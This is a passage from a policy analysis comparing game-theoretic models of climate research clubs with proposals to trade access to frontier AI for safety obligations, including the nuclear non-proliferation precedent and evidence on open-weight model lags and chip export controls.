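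A treaty can improve on this because the countries don't need to spend as much as 225. Sixteen countries sign, spend a total of 60 on research, and each adopt the technology at a cost of 3.75. Members get 8.5 each and the four outsiders get 16 each, for an average of 10, compared with 13.29 under full cooperation. If one member left, the remaining 15 would get only 7.25 each by keeping the treaty. They would do better to dissolve it, which would return them and the country that left to 7.75 each.

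This stability depends on what countries expect after a collapse. Nobody doing any research is also an equilibrium, and it gives every country a payoff of 0. If countries expected that outcome, a coalition of 15 would not dissolve, so the sixteenth country could safely leave. The stable coalition would have ten members, each with a payoff of only 0.5. Hoel and de Zeeuw found a similarly poor result when the technology is too expensive for countries to develop without a treaty.

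Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, was even more optimistic. Members again share all their research and set their spending jointly, while a fraction λ of that research reaches outsiders. But once a country can use enough research, its emissions fall to zero and more research has no value. Adopting the technology costs nothing.

Rubio proved that a full coalition is stable if climate damage is high enough and λ is below a limit, which is 0.68 for ten countries. The limit comes from the method of proof, and Rubio expected the result to hold above it too. A higher λ lowers the damage the proof requires, so in this model leaks help stabilize the coalition, as long as outsiders still learn less than members. The table gives an example with ten countries and a λ of 0.05.

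| Damage per unit of emissions | Signatories | Increase in payoffs if all ten cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 0.107 | 10 | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 58.8% |

Here, unlike in Barrett's model, the coalition is largest when cooperation is worth most. In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, every new member leads the others to do more research, which makes leaving more attractive. In Rubio's model, the total amount needed is fixed, so a new member reduces how much each of the others must do.

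When the damage is 0.107, a country that leaves the full coalition saves 0.04 in research costs but suffers 0.93 in damage from its own emissions. The other nine countries still eliminate their emissions, but the leaver can use only 5% of their research and doesn't do enough of its own to make up for this, so it keeps polluting. When the damage is 0.25, leaving saves nothing on research, because the country would do 0.179 units outside the coalition and 0.1 inside.

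In Rubio's model, research always succeeds, countries are identical, and adopting the clean technology is free. Rubio expected that large differences in research costs could make the full coalition unstable when damage is low. The assumption of free adoption may matter more. If using the technology cost a country more than it gained from its own cleaner economy, as Barrett assumed, members would have a reason to leave even after the research was finished.

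### Which decisions to leave out of the treaty

Eichner and Kollenbach also tested treaties that leave some decisions about emissions, research and renewable energy capacity to each member. Their treaty covering all three had attracted few countries. The game runs over many periods, and members choose how long the treaty lasts. Eichner and Kollenbach fitted the model to the 30 largest emitters in 2019, with a tenth of each country's technology reaching outsiders (λ = 0.1).

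The paper uses a range of values for how fully members would share technology and how strongly countries value energy, because it had no estimates of either. The last column of the table applies the paper's formulas to the case where members share everything and countries place a moderate value on energy (1/b = 40 in the paper's notation).

| What members decide together | Largest stable coalition across the range | Largest stable coalition in one case |
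|---|---|---|
| Emissions, research and capacity | 3 to 5 | 3 |
| Emissions and capacity | 3 | 3 |
| Emissions | up to 30 | 7 |
| Emissions, with technology transfers between members | up to 30 | 8 or 9 |
| Emissions and research | up to 30 | 30 |

Leaving renewable capacity out of the treaty makes larger coalitions possible. Near the end of a treaty, members build too little capacity because they don't expect to receive the full benefit under the next one. If a country leaves, the remaining members prefer a one-period treaty, after which the old coalition can form again. They therefore cut back on capacity immediately, and their emissions rise. Those emissions harm the country that left, which makes leaving less attractive. If the treaty also fixes capacity, this deterrent disappears. Battaglini and Harstad had already found the mechanism in a model without research.

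Deciding on research together brings free-riding back less strongly in Eichner and Kollenbach's model than in El-Sayed and Rubio's. In Eichner and Kollenbach's model, the technology makes renewable capacity cheaper or reduces climate damage for the country that uses it, so outsiders gain only from the part of the technology that leaks to them. In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, outsiders gain from every emission cut the research makes possible.

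When all 30 countries sign the treaty on emissions and research, it achieves the best possible outcome. But the number that would sign depends heavily on the value of energy. At 1/b = 60, the same formulas give this treaty at most seven members, so the calibration does not show that a full coalition is likely.

### Selling the technology to outsiders

A club can also sell its research instead of withholding it. Greaker and Hjort (2023), in *International cooperation on the environment*, proposed a patent pool whose members use a new technology free while outsiders pay a license fee. The pool charges the highest fee at which outsiders will still buy. Members gain from every sale, so they don't need to threaten an exclusion that they might later regret. The sales also spread the technology, so outsiders abate more.

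Each member pays a fixed amount for a chance to develop the technology, and the club starts only if enough countries join. This minimum makes countries willing to invest, because each knows that others will too. If every attempt fails, the club dissolves.

In an example with ten countries, Greaker and Hjort reported that all ten would join when each investment costs between 7.5 and 17.5, although no country would invest alone. Their formulas and stated parameters instead give a range of about 13 to 21, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but in both cases there is a range of costs at which all ten join. At higher costs, Greaker and Hjort expected only three or four members.

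Once the technology exists, members could leave the club, pay the fee and abate less. To prevent this, the club sets in advance how much members will abate at each possible size. With ten members, each abates 21 units, the level that is best for all ten together. If one left, the other nine would have to cut their abatement to about 12 units each to make it worse off than if it had stayed.

Greaker and Hjort considered this plan credible. But if none of the nine also left, they would each do better by abating 19 units, so they would be tempted to abandon the plan. The license fee removes the need to exclude outsiders from the technology, but the club still relies on a threat about abatement.

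### Overlapping clubs

Countries can also belong to several research clubs at once. *Overlapping Climate Clubs* (Silva and Yamaguchi, 2021) studies joint research on capturing and storing carbon dioxide, where China and the European Union already have many separate partnerships. In the model, countries learn from each partner, but every extra partner makes collaboration less efficient because researchers don't fully trust one another. An arrangement is stable if no country or group would gain by breaking away. A breakaway by a group counts only if no part of that group would then break away from it.

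When these losses are small, every country joins, even if there are 197 countries. With three countries and larger losses, one country works with both of the others, which don't work with each other. As the losses grow further, two countries work together without the third, and eventually none collaborate.

These results assume that each country chooses its research alone. Silva and Yamaguchi also let club members pay one another to equalize their payoffs. Since members then share the gains, each chooses the amount of research that is best for the club. The full coalition is no longer stable, and with about 197 countries only 70 join, even without losses from distrust.

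The table shows the smallest case, with three countries and no such losses. The numbers come from the model's formulas, and payoffs exclude each country's fixed income.

| Arrangement | Total emission cuts | Total payoff | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collaboration | 0.750 | 1.313 | no |
| All three collaborate, no payments | 0.833 | 1.417 | yes, if clubs cannot make payments |
| Two collaborate, with payments | 0.875 | 1.406 | yes, if clubs can make payments |
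| All three collaborate, with payments | 0.938 | 1.441 | no |

Allowing payments reduces membership from three countries to two but increases emission cuts. The total payoff is slightly lower because the third country misses out on the research. Silva and Yamaguchi concluded that banning payments can make the world better off when trust is high.

No research leaks to outsiders in this model. In an earlier version, *Overlapping Climate Clubs under Transaction Costs* (2018), Silva and Yamaguchi noted that leaks would weaken the incentive to join.

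### More members or deeper cuts

El-Sayed and Rubio's agreement to share only results is the clearest example among these models of attracting members by requiring little of them. To judge how much is lost by requiring so little, one has to compare it with another agreement that would also be stable. The next table returns to their ten-country case with no spillover and uses the same units as before.

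| Agreement | Signatories | Emission cuts due to research | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Share results only | 10 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Set research jointly | 6 | 1,300 | 911 |
| Set research jointly (unstable) | 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

Six countries that set their research jointly cut emissions by 30% more than ten countries that only share results, and the average payoff is almost the same. The number of signatories is therefore a misleading measure of how much an agreement does for the climate.

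With a hundred countries, however, sharing results achieves about 2% of the gain from full cooperation, while a stable coalition of six achieves only 0.0025%. Sharing results is then far better, even though it requires less of members.

Differences between countries can also inflate membership. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), Pavlova and de Zeeuw found in 2013 that large coalitions of unlike countries are stable only if they include countries that contribute little to reducing emissions.

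In Rubio's model and under Eichner and Kollenbach's treaty on emissions and research, countries can all sign and still do most or all of what is worth doing. But Rubio's result requires a technology that ends the problem once countries have done enough research, and Eichner and Kollenbach's requires a favorable value of a parameter that nobody has measured.

A members-only benefit can also work against the purpose of the agreement. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Long Coalition Leads to Shrink?*, compares sanctions on outsiders with benefits for members, such as shared technology, lower tariffs and easier investment. The benefits again raised total payoffs more than sanctions did, but sanctions produced larger emission cuts with coalitions of similar size.

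The difference arises partly because Cai and colleagues model the benefit as an increase in what members earn from production, and production causes emissions. A member therefore has more reason to stay in the coalition, but cutting its emissions also costs it more.

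## Proposals that offer AI access in return for safety obligations

Since 2023, several writers on AI governance have proposed an exchange like the one in the climate models. Countries would accept safety rules and in return get access to advanced AI, a share of the revenue from it, or entry to the members' markets.

Two early proposals appeared in 2023. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, called for a joint laboratory with a monopoly on developing the most advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most work at least as well as people.) *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager and co-authors, suggested that an international body certify each country's AI regulation and that certified countries restrict trade with uncertified ones.

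Later papers varied the terms of this exchange. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, considered making AI access depend on joining a safety agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, urged democracies to close their markets to AI services that cannot be shown to be safe.

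| Proposal | Obligation | Members' benefit | Supplier | Who may join | If a country refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Ban large training runs outside the joint laboratory | Scientific results and a share of economic gains | The laboratory | Any country | Members withhold AI chips and the means to make them |
| Trager and co-authors | Regulate AI to an international standard | Trade in AI-related goods | Other certified countries | Any country that meets the standard | Members ban its AI-related goods and may withhold hardware |
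| Dennis and colleagues | Take part in a safety agreement | AI systems, the resources to build them, or money | Countries with frontier developers | Depends on the agreement | It goes without the benefit |
| Scher and colleagues | Stop work toward superintelligence and accept chip monitoring | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | The US–China coalition | All countries | Sanctions, export controls and, if needed, disruption of its projects |
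| Catalini and colleagues | Meet verifiable safety standards | Access to large markets | The democracies | Democracies | Members block its uncertified AI services |

### Pooled research, supplied access and trade restrictions

The climate models describe research that members pool, and among the AI proposals only the joint laboratory resembles this. Every member of a research club both contributes and receives, so each new member makes the club more valuable. Supplied access differs because it goes only from countries that have frontier AI to countries that lack it. Trade restrictions differ because they take away something that countries had before the agreement.

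The six-country example, again with only illustrative numbers, can show why this matters for membership. A country that left the full coalition would lose the same 7.5 in each case, exactly what it would gain on abatement.

In the research club, each partner's research is worth 1.5. With supplied access, one country lets every other member use its AI, which is worth 7.5 to each of them. Under the trade restriction, members stop trading with outsiders, and each trading partner is worth 1.5.

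| | Leaving 3 | Leaving 4 | Leaving 5 | Leaving 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on abatement | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Loss of pooled research | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Loss of supplied access | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Net loss of trade | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Pooled research and supplied access can hold a small coalition together while it grows, but a trade restriction cannot. In a coalition of three, each member can trade with only two countries, but a member that leaves can trade with the three outsiders. The coalition holds only once it has four members, so enough countries have to adopt the restriction together. Groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment had difficulty doing this.

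Supplied access has a different weakness in that it gives the supplier no incentive to join, because the supplier has its own AI either way. The row in the table applies only to the five recipients. If the supplier left the full coalition and the others stayed, it would gain 7.5 by free-riding. It might stay if it expected its exit to end the supply and drive others out too. If the coalition then shrank to three, the former supplier would get 6 as an outsider, compared with 12.5 in the full coalition (ignoring the cost of supplying access). Whether it stays therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

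The benefit also has to match the burden of the rule, which varies widely between proposals. Most apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. They recommended a conditional treaty, under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large projects and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

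A country with no prospect of training such models gives up little by signing, so modest benefits might attract it. Countries with leading developers give up far more, and they would also have to supply the benefits.

### One laboratory for all members

MAGIC comes closest to a research club because its members would put their leading experts into one secure facility. Each government would order cloud-computing companies to block training runs above a threshold, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations. Governments would verify one another's enforcement. Work on specialized AI, such as software that reads medical images, could continue outside the facility.

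The first rewards would be scientific results, perhaps including new medical treatments. Sharing these with another country costs little or nothing, so the laboratory could give them to every member. If it later built general-purpose systems that it considered safe, members would also share the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted an early, credible promise that any country could join, both for fairness and because the ban works better when more countries take part.

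The laboratory would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries, because a method that makes a small model safer by getting more out of it could also make the largest models much more powerful. Members might therefore not see the research itself, and for most governments MAGIC would work more like supplied access than pooled research.

Hausenloy and colleagues expected countries to join for the economic benefits and greater global safety. Under the logic of the climate models, only the economic benefits are a reason to join, because a country outside the agreement would also be safer. Hausenloy and colleagues assert this incentive without modeling it, and they explicitly set aside political feasibility.

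Under the proposal, members would withhold AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from countries that refused to sign or broke the rules, a penalty with no close parallel in the research club. Withholding chips makes it harder for a country to build the AI that the agreement prohibits, whereas withholding clean technology may lead a country to pollute more. Members therefore have a reason to carry out the threat, although they would also lose sales. For the same reason, supplying computing power to members gives them more of what they would need to break the agreement.

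### Access as a reward for joining

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose separate institutions for access and safety rules. A Frontier AI Collaborative, run by governments and companies, would bring advanced AI to countries that lack it, somewhat as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

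They listed getting countries to participate as a main difficulty for the second institution, and suggested only "more speculatively" that access could help. Linking the two would require a further decision of the kind Carraro and Marchiori studied. The Collaborative would also be limited in what it could offer, because systems with dangerous uses might be too risky to distribute widely, and many of the countries it was meant to help lack the infrastructure and training to benefit.

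Dennis and colleagues argued more directly that countries might ignore common safety standards to protect their own AI industries, and that making access to AI conditional on following those standards could change that. As an example, they cited O'Keefe's idea of an American initiative, modeled on nuclear cooperation, whose members would commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members.

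They distinguished three things a supplier could share:

- resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and training methods;
- the use of finished systems, through applications, a remote connection (an API) or openly released models;
- money, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue.

Ordinary access to AI would be a poor reward for signing an agreement, because most countries already have it without signing one. In January 2025, people in most of the world could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. To make access a reward, a supplier would have to cut off countries that don't sign or reserve something better for those that do. The next section considers whether a supplier could do either.

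Recipients have reasons to be wary too. Dennis and colleagues warned that a supplier could break its promise once a country depended on its AI, leaving that country more vulnerable than if it had never accepted the offer. Strict conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models, could also keep a country from building its own AI industry. And powerful countries could demand concessions unrelated to safety by threatening to withdraw access.

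The formal work that Dennis and colleagues cited on this subject is about racing rather than membership. Sharing AI's benefits makes losing a race less harmful, so a country that is behind has less reason to take risks to catch up. But a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) suggests that some kinds of sharing can make a race more intense. If the leader shares its technology, the country behind has a better chance of winning and may enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing money or access to a finished product might not have this effect. None of this work shows how many countries would sign in return for access.

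Another proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes how a group of allies might distribute a jointly developed model. A US-led partnership of governments and companies would train the model in a facility secure enough to resist espionage by other states. Users in participating countries could connect to it centrally, or the partnership could transfer a copy to a licensed organization in each country. A local copy could run faster and more efficiently, but the partnership might not be able to recover it from a country that left, whereas it could end a central connection at once.

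Scher and colleagues asked much more of members. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than developers used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

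Access plays a small part in this plan. Scher and colleagues expected American and Chinese influence to attract nearly all other countries, with security, AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions as inducements. The United States and China would themselves sign because they feared the consequences of continuing development. By the proposal's estimate, an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Each country therefore has a reason to want the other in the agreement, much as a few countries sign in the basic climate game without a club. Scher and colleagues did not model this, and they acknowledged that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

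Some proposals treat exclusive access to AI as a risk. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the monopolization of computing power, data, algorithms and chip manufacturing among its risks. It recommends coordinated management and equitable access, with the World Trade Organization's rules on fair access as one model. Reserving AI for signatories would fit this approach only if every country had a realistic chance of signing.

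Governments have also offered AI benefits for broader diplomatic reasons. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 lists shared benefits as one of its three basic principles, and the American Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues cited both as evidence that leading AI powers see such offers as a way to advance their foreign policy.

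### Closing markets to countries that refuse

Under Trager and co-authors' scheme, an International AI Organization would certify whole countries, not individual companies. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries if AI was used anywhere in the goods' supply chain, and could also refuse to export specialized AI hardware to those countries.

A country might have to enforce these bans itself to remain certified. A member that kept trading with an outsider would then risk losing its trade with every other member, although the members could agree to waive the rule.

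Catalini and colleagues favored restricting market access over controlling chips, because they expected chip controls to fail as developers learned to train capable models with less computing power. Under their proposal, democracies would admit AI services only from providers that could prove they met safety standards. Cryptographic records, which are difficult to forge, would let a buyer check which version of a model the provider had used. The democracies' combined purchasing power would then make safety profitable for developers elsewhere.

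A company could qualify for these markets even if its own government rejected the standards, much as outsiders also followed the technical standard in Lessmann and Edenhofer's model. But the standards would apply only to AI services sold to members. A government could still let its army or domestic companies use systems that no member would admit. Certification of the whole country could take such systems into account.

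Catalini and colleagues formally model the cost of automating work compared with the cost of checking the results, but they do not derive which countries would join the coalition of democracies. They assert that its purchasing power would be enough. They describe competition over AI safety as a prisoner's dilemma, which is harsher than the game of chicken in the climate models, so the threat to close markets would have to be strong enough to bring in even the first members.

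### The nuclear bargain

The usual precedent for exchanging technology for restraint is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It developed from Atoms for Peace, a program of civilian nuclear cooperation that President Eisenhower proposed in 1953. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

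The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty differs from a research club because a few advanced countries and the IAEA provide the reactors, training and technical help, and most recipients have little to offer in exchange. These benefits have also not been strictly reserved for members. India never signed the treaty and tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their restrictions on civilian nuclear trade.

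*Supply to Deny* (Gibbons, 2019) used case studies of governments' decisions to show that nuclear assistance was an effective way of persuading them to join the treaty. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to obtain technology from Western suppliers. But Egypt, which had not accepted the IAEA's most demanding inspection agreement, later turned to Russia and China for nuclear technology. A supplier that asks for less can undermine the bargain, and the same could happen with AI if the United States and China offered access on different terms.

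### Did nuclear assistance help countries build weapons?

The technology that a linked agreement offers to attract members might also help them break the agreement's rules. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, concluded that civilian nuclear assistance makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to succeed in building them. His statistical analysis covers more than 2,000 bilateral cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. The effect was stronger for countries facing security threats, and it extended to seemingly harmless help such as training scientists or supplying power reactors.

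Fuhrmann's article drew a published exchange, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's earlier study, *Importing the Bomb*, covered only transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology. It found that these transfers were an important cause of proliferation, which fits a more limited worry than Fuhrmann's.

Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's Technical Cooperation program. It is the most widely available nuclear assistance, and the closest to what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries in return for not building weapons, but they noted that earlier studies had ignored it. They found that countries that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for producing and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Some of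 those steps can also produce material for a bomb.

Others doubt that civilian programs are so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argued that international cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" developing countries' capacity to build weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries with and without nuclear power programs. Those with programs were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with power programs were not significantly more likely to succeed.

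Miller accepted that a nuclear power program makes building a bomb technically easier, since it trains engineers, produces plutonium and provides an innocent explanation for buying equipment. But it also has two political effects that make a weapons program harder to pursue. Foreign suppliers, visible reactors and inspections make secret weapons work easier to detect, and a country that relies on nuclear power has more to lose from sanctions. The evidence for both effects was preliminary, and Miller attributed them largely to governments' efforts to keep civilian programs from leading to weapons.

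These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. A country can have a nuclear cooperation agreement without ever building a power plant, and a power plant does not require equipment for enriching uranium. Miller counts even the work of Brown and Kaplow and of Kroenig among the research suggesting that power programs themselves have a surprisingly weak association with proliferation. Help with making bomb material looks riskier than help with generating electricity, though Fuhrmann's result for ordinary assistance is the main one that conflicts with this.

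It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help. Recipients might have pursued weapons more often than other countries even without assistance. Comparing the two groups also doesn't show how the whole bargain performed, since fewer countries might have joined the treaty and accepted inspections without the offer of technology. Assistance could have both enlarged the membership, as Gibbons argues, and made some recipients more dangerous, as Fuhrmann argues.

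A model that members use through a supplier's servers is the nearest AI equivalent of a nuclear power plant under inspection, because the supplier can observe how it is used and cut off access. Model weights, large numbers of chips and training methods are closer to enrichment equipment, because they help a country build or modify its own systems. A supplier worried about violations would therefore prefer to offer remote use, while a government that feared losing access it had come to depend on would prefer the weights and chips.

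## Can access to frontier AI be kept to members?

Access to frontier AI can reward countries for signing a safety agreement only if they would lose something by staying outside. In the climate models, non-members lose less when more of the members' research leaks to them (a higher λ). For AI, λ also has to account for substitutes, because a country that can get nearly equivalent AI elsewhere loses little by refusing to sign.

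### Use through an interface

Most people use the leading models over the internet, so the developer can close an account at any time, and its government can order it to refuse customers from a particular country.

Developers don't have to offer every model to everyone. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Under an agreement, members could get each new model some months before anyone else.

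Keeping outsiders away from frontier AI would require every leading developer to refuse them, because an outsider refused by one company could buy a similar model from another. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were within about three points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Three points is less than three months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. All three companies are American, so the US government could require them to refuse outsiders, but a club without the United States could not.

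Outsiders can also copy some of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to prevent it, with some success. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), people familiar with the matter said the Chinese company Z.ai had missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and one of them partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. Suppliers can therefore reduce distillation, but every new member country adds users who could copy the model this way and pass the copy on.

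### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that keeps them secret can deny anyone access to the model. But some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computers. Nobody can take these open-weight models back, so a country could still use them if every developer that keeps its weights secret refused to serve that country.

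*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so a country relying on these models is usually further behind than the lag at launch suggests.

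Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's version of the index for hacking and computer security. CAISI (2026) in the United States and AISI in Britain, both government bodies, run their own tests.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
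| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four or six months, depending on the definition of catching up. Its scores are uncertain, so it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If catching up means scoring higher than a closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, the lag is four months. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher, the lag is six months.

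The true gap is probably larger than these figures. They leave out models that closed developers have not released, and Epoch noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. A model that is slightly behind overall can also be much further behind in a particular field. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at designing website interfaces. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its cyber skills and found them significantly below those of the newest frontier models.

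The lag also depends on which countries' developers publish. If Chinese companies stopped, outsiders would have to rely on American open-weight models such as Amazon Ergo, and the lag would grow from 93 days to 177. If everyone stopped, outsiders would keep the models they had already downloaded but fall further behind every day. An agreement that included both the United States and China could therefore lower λ by restricting publication. Without China, members could ban Chinese models at home, but other countries could still use them.

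Refusing access may also weaken safety. CAISI warned that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. A country that loses access to a closed model, whose developer can watch for misuse, may switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

### Computing power

Advanced chips are easier to withhold than models because chips can't be downloaded. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers abroad.

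A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if a data center uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for such chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because they could end up elsewhere, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

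According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each new model still launched 64 days behind the frontier, Moonshot's latest model would be about five months behind on average with a release every six months, and about eight months behind with one release a year. The lag at launch would probably grow too, adding to that three-month difference. However, other companies might fill some of the gap, and the forecast comes from unnamed people a week after the rule took effect.

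Outsiders can partly make up for missing chips by using them more efficiently. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored within two points of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing to train, although Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computing speculative. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it said matched models about three to four times its size. Catalini and colleagues expected chip controls to fail because of this kind of progress.

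But a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. Without enough chips, it could download an excellent open-weight model but couldn't offer it to most of its companies. Withholding computing power also makes published weights less useful to outsiders.

### Research knowledge

Developers can also keep their training methods secret, and publishing a model's weights does not reveal them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full account of training data that the usual definition of open source requires. But a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of its national model, so some of this knowledge is available to everyone.

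Outsiders have nevertheless built models nearly as good. Moonshot came so close to GPT-5 with a tenth of the computing that it must have used very efficient methods or trained its model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. The benchmark scores don't show whether outsiders' progress came from published papers, researchers who changed jobs, independent discovery or distillation. If it came mostly from distillation, the members' methods are better protected than the short lag suggests, and outsiders would struggle to move beyond the models they copied.

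Research knowledge is also useful only to countries that can apply it. A government with no large AI developer and few chips would gain little even from a complete description of how to train a frontier model.

### How much is a lag of a few months worth?

Epoch reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a six-month lag equals a gap of about 7 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag equals about 3.6 points. From January to May 2026, Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is almost seven months of progress, which is closer to Epoch's stricter lag than to its four-month figure. According to Mozilla, the gap had narrowed to five points by September 1.

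A higher-scoring model adds value mainly on tasks that it can do and the other model can't. Mozilla compared closed and open-weight models by the length of the tasks they could handle, measured by how long the same work takes a person. Either kind was good enough for tasks of under eight hours. Closed models could also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, which open-weight models reached about four months later.

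Customers' choices suggest that the older ability is often enough. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, reported in July that Chinese open-weight models were gaining wider adoption overseas. Many of their users could buy the best closed models, but open-weight models tend to be cheaper, and companies can customize them and run them on their own systems. Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it on one text leaderboard, according to Axios. Where customers are content with such a model, λ is close to 1. But the customers that switch probably need the newest models least, so their choices don't show what the frontier is worth to everyone else.

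A simple formula shows when a lag matters. Suppose the value of what the best models can do doubles every T months, and outsiders are always d months behind. They then get a share

λ = 2^(−d/T)

of what members get. The lag matters more when the value of AI is growing quickly, as the table shows. (This is an illustration, since nobody has measured T.)

| Value of AI doubles every | λ with a lag of 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
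|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Mozilla estimated that the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. If value grew in proportion to task length, λ would be 0.57. But value probably grows more slowly, because much useful work consists of short tasks or can be broken into them.

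A lead of a few months matters most when the result depends on having a better model than an opponent, and computer security is the clearest case. A model that finds software flaws helps its owner repair them, or attack others who haven't. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare. Early access would therefore be valuable to a government, although some of the benefit would still reach outsiders, who are safer when members repair software that the whole world uses.

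Early access also matters in military planning and AI research. A company that uses the best model to build the next one may extend its lead, while an airline that adopts a better customer-service model six months late loses little.

### Will the advantage last?

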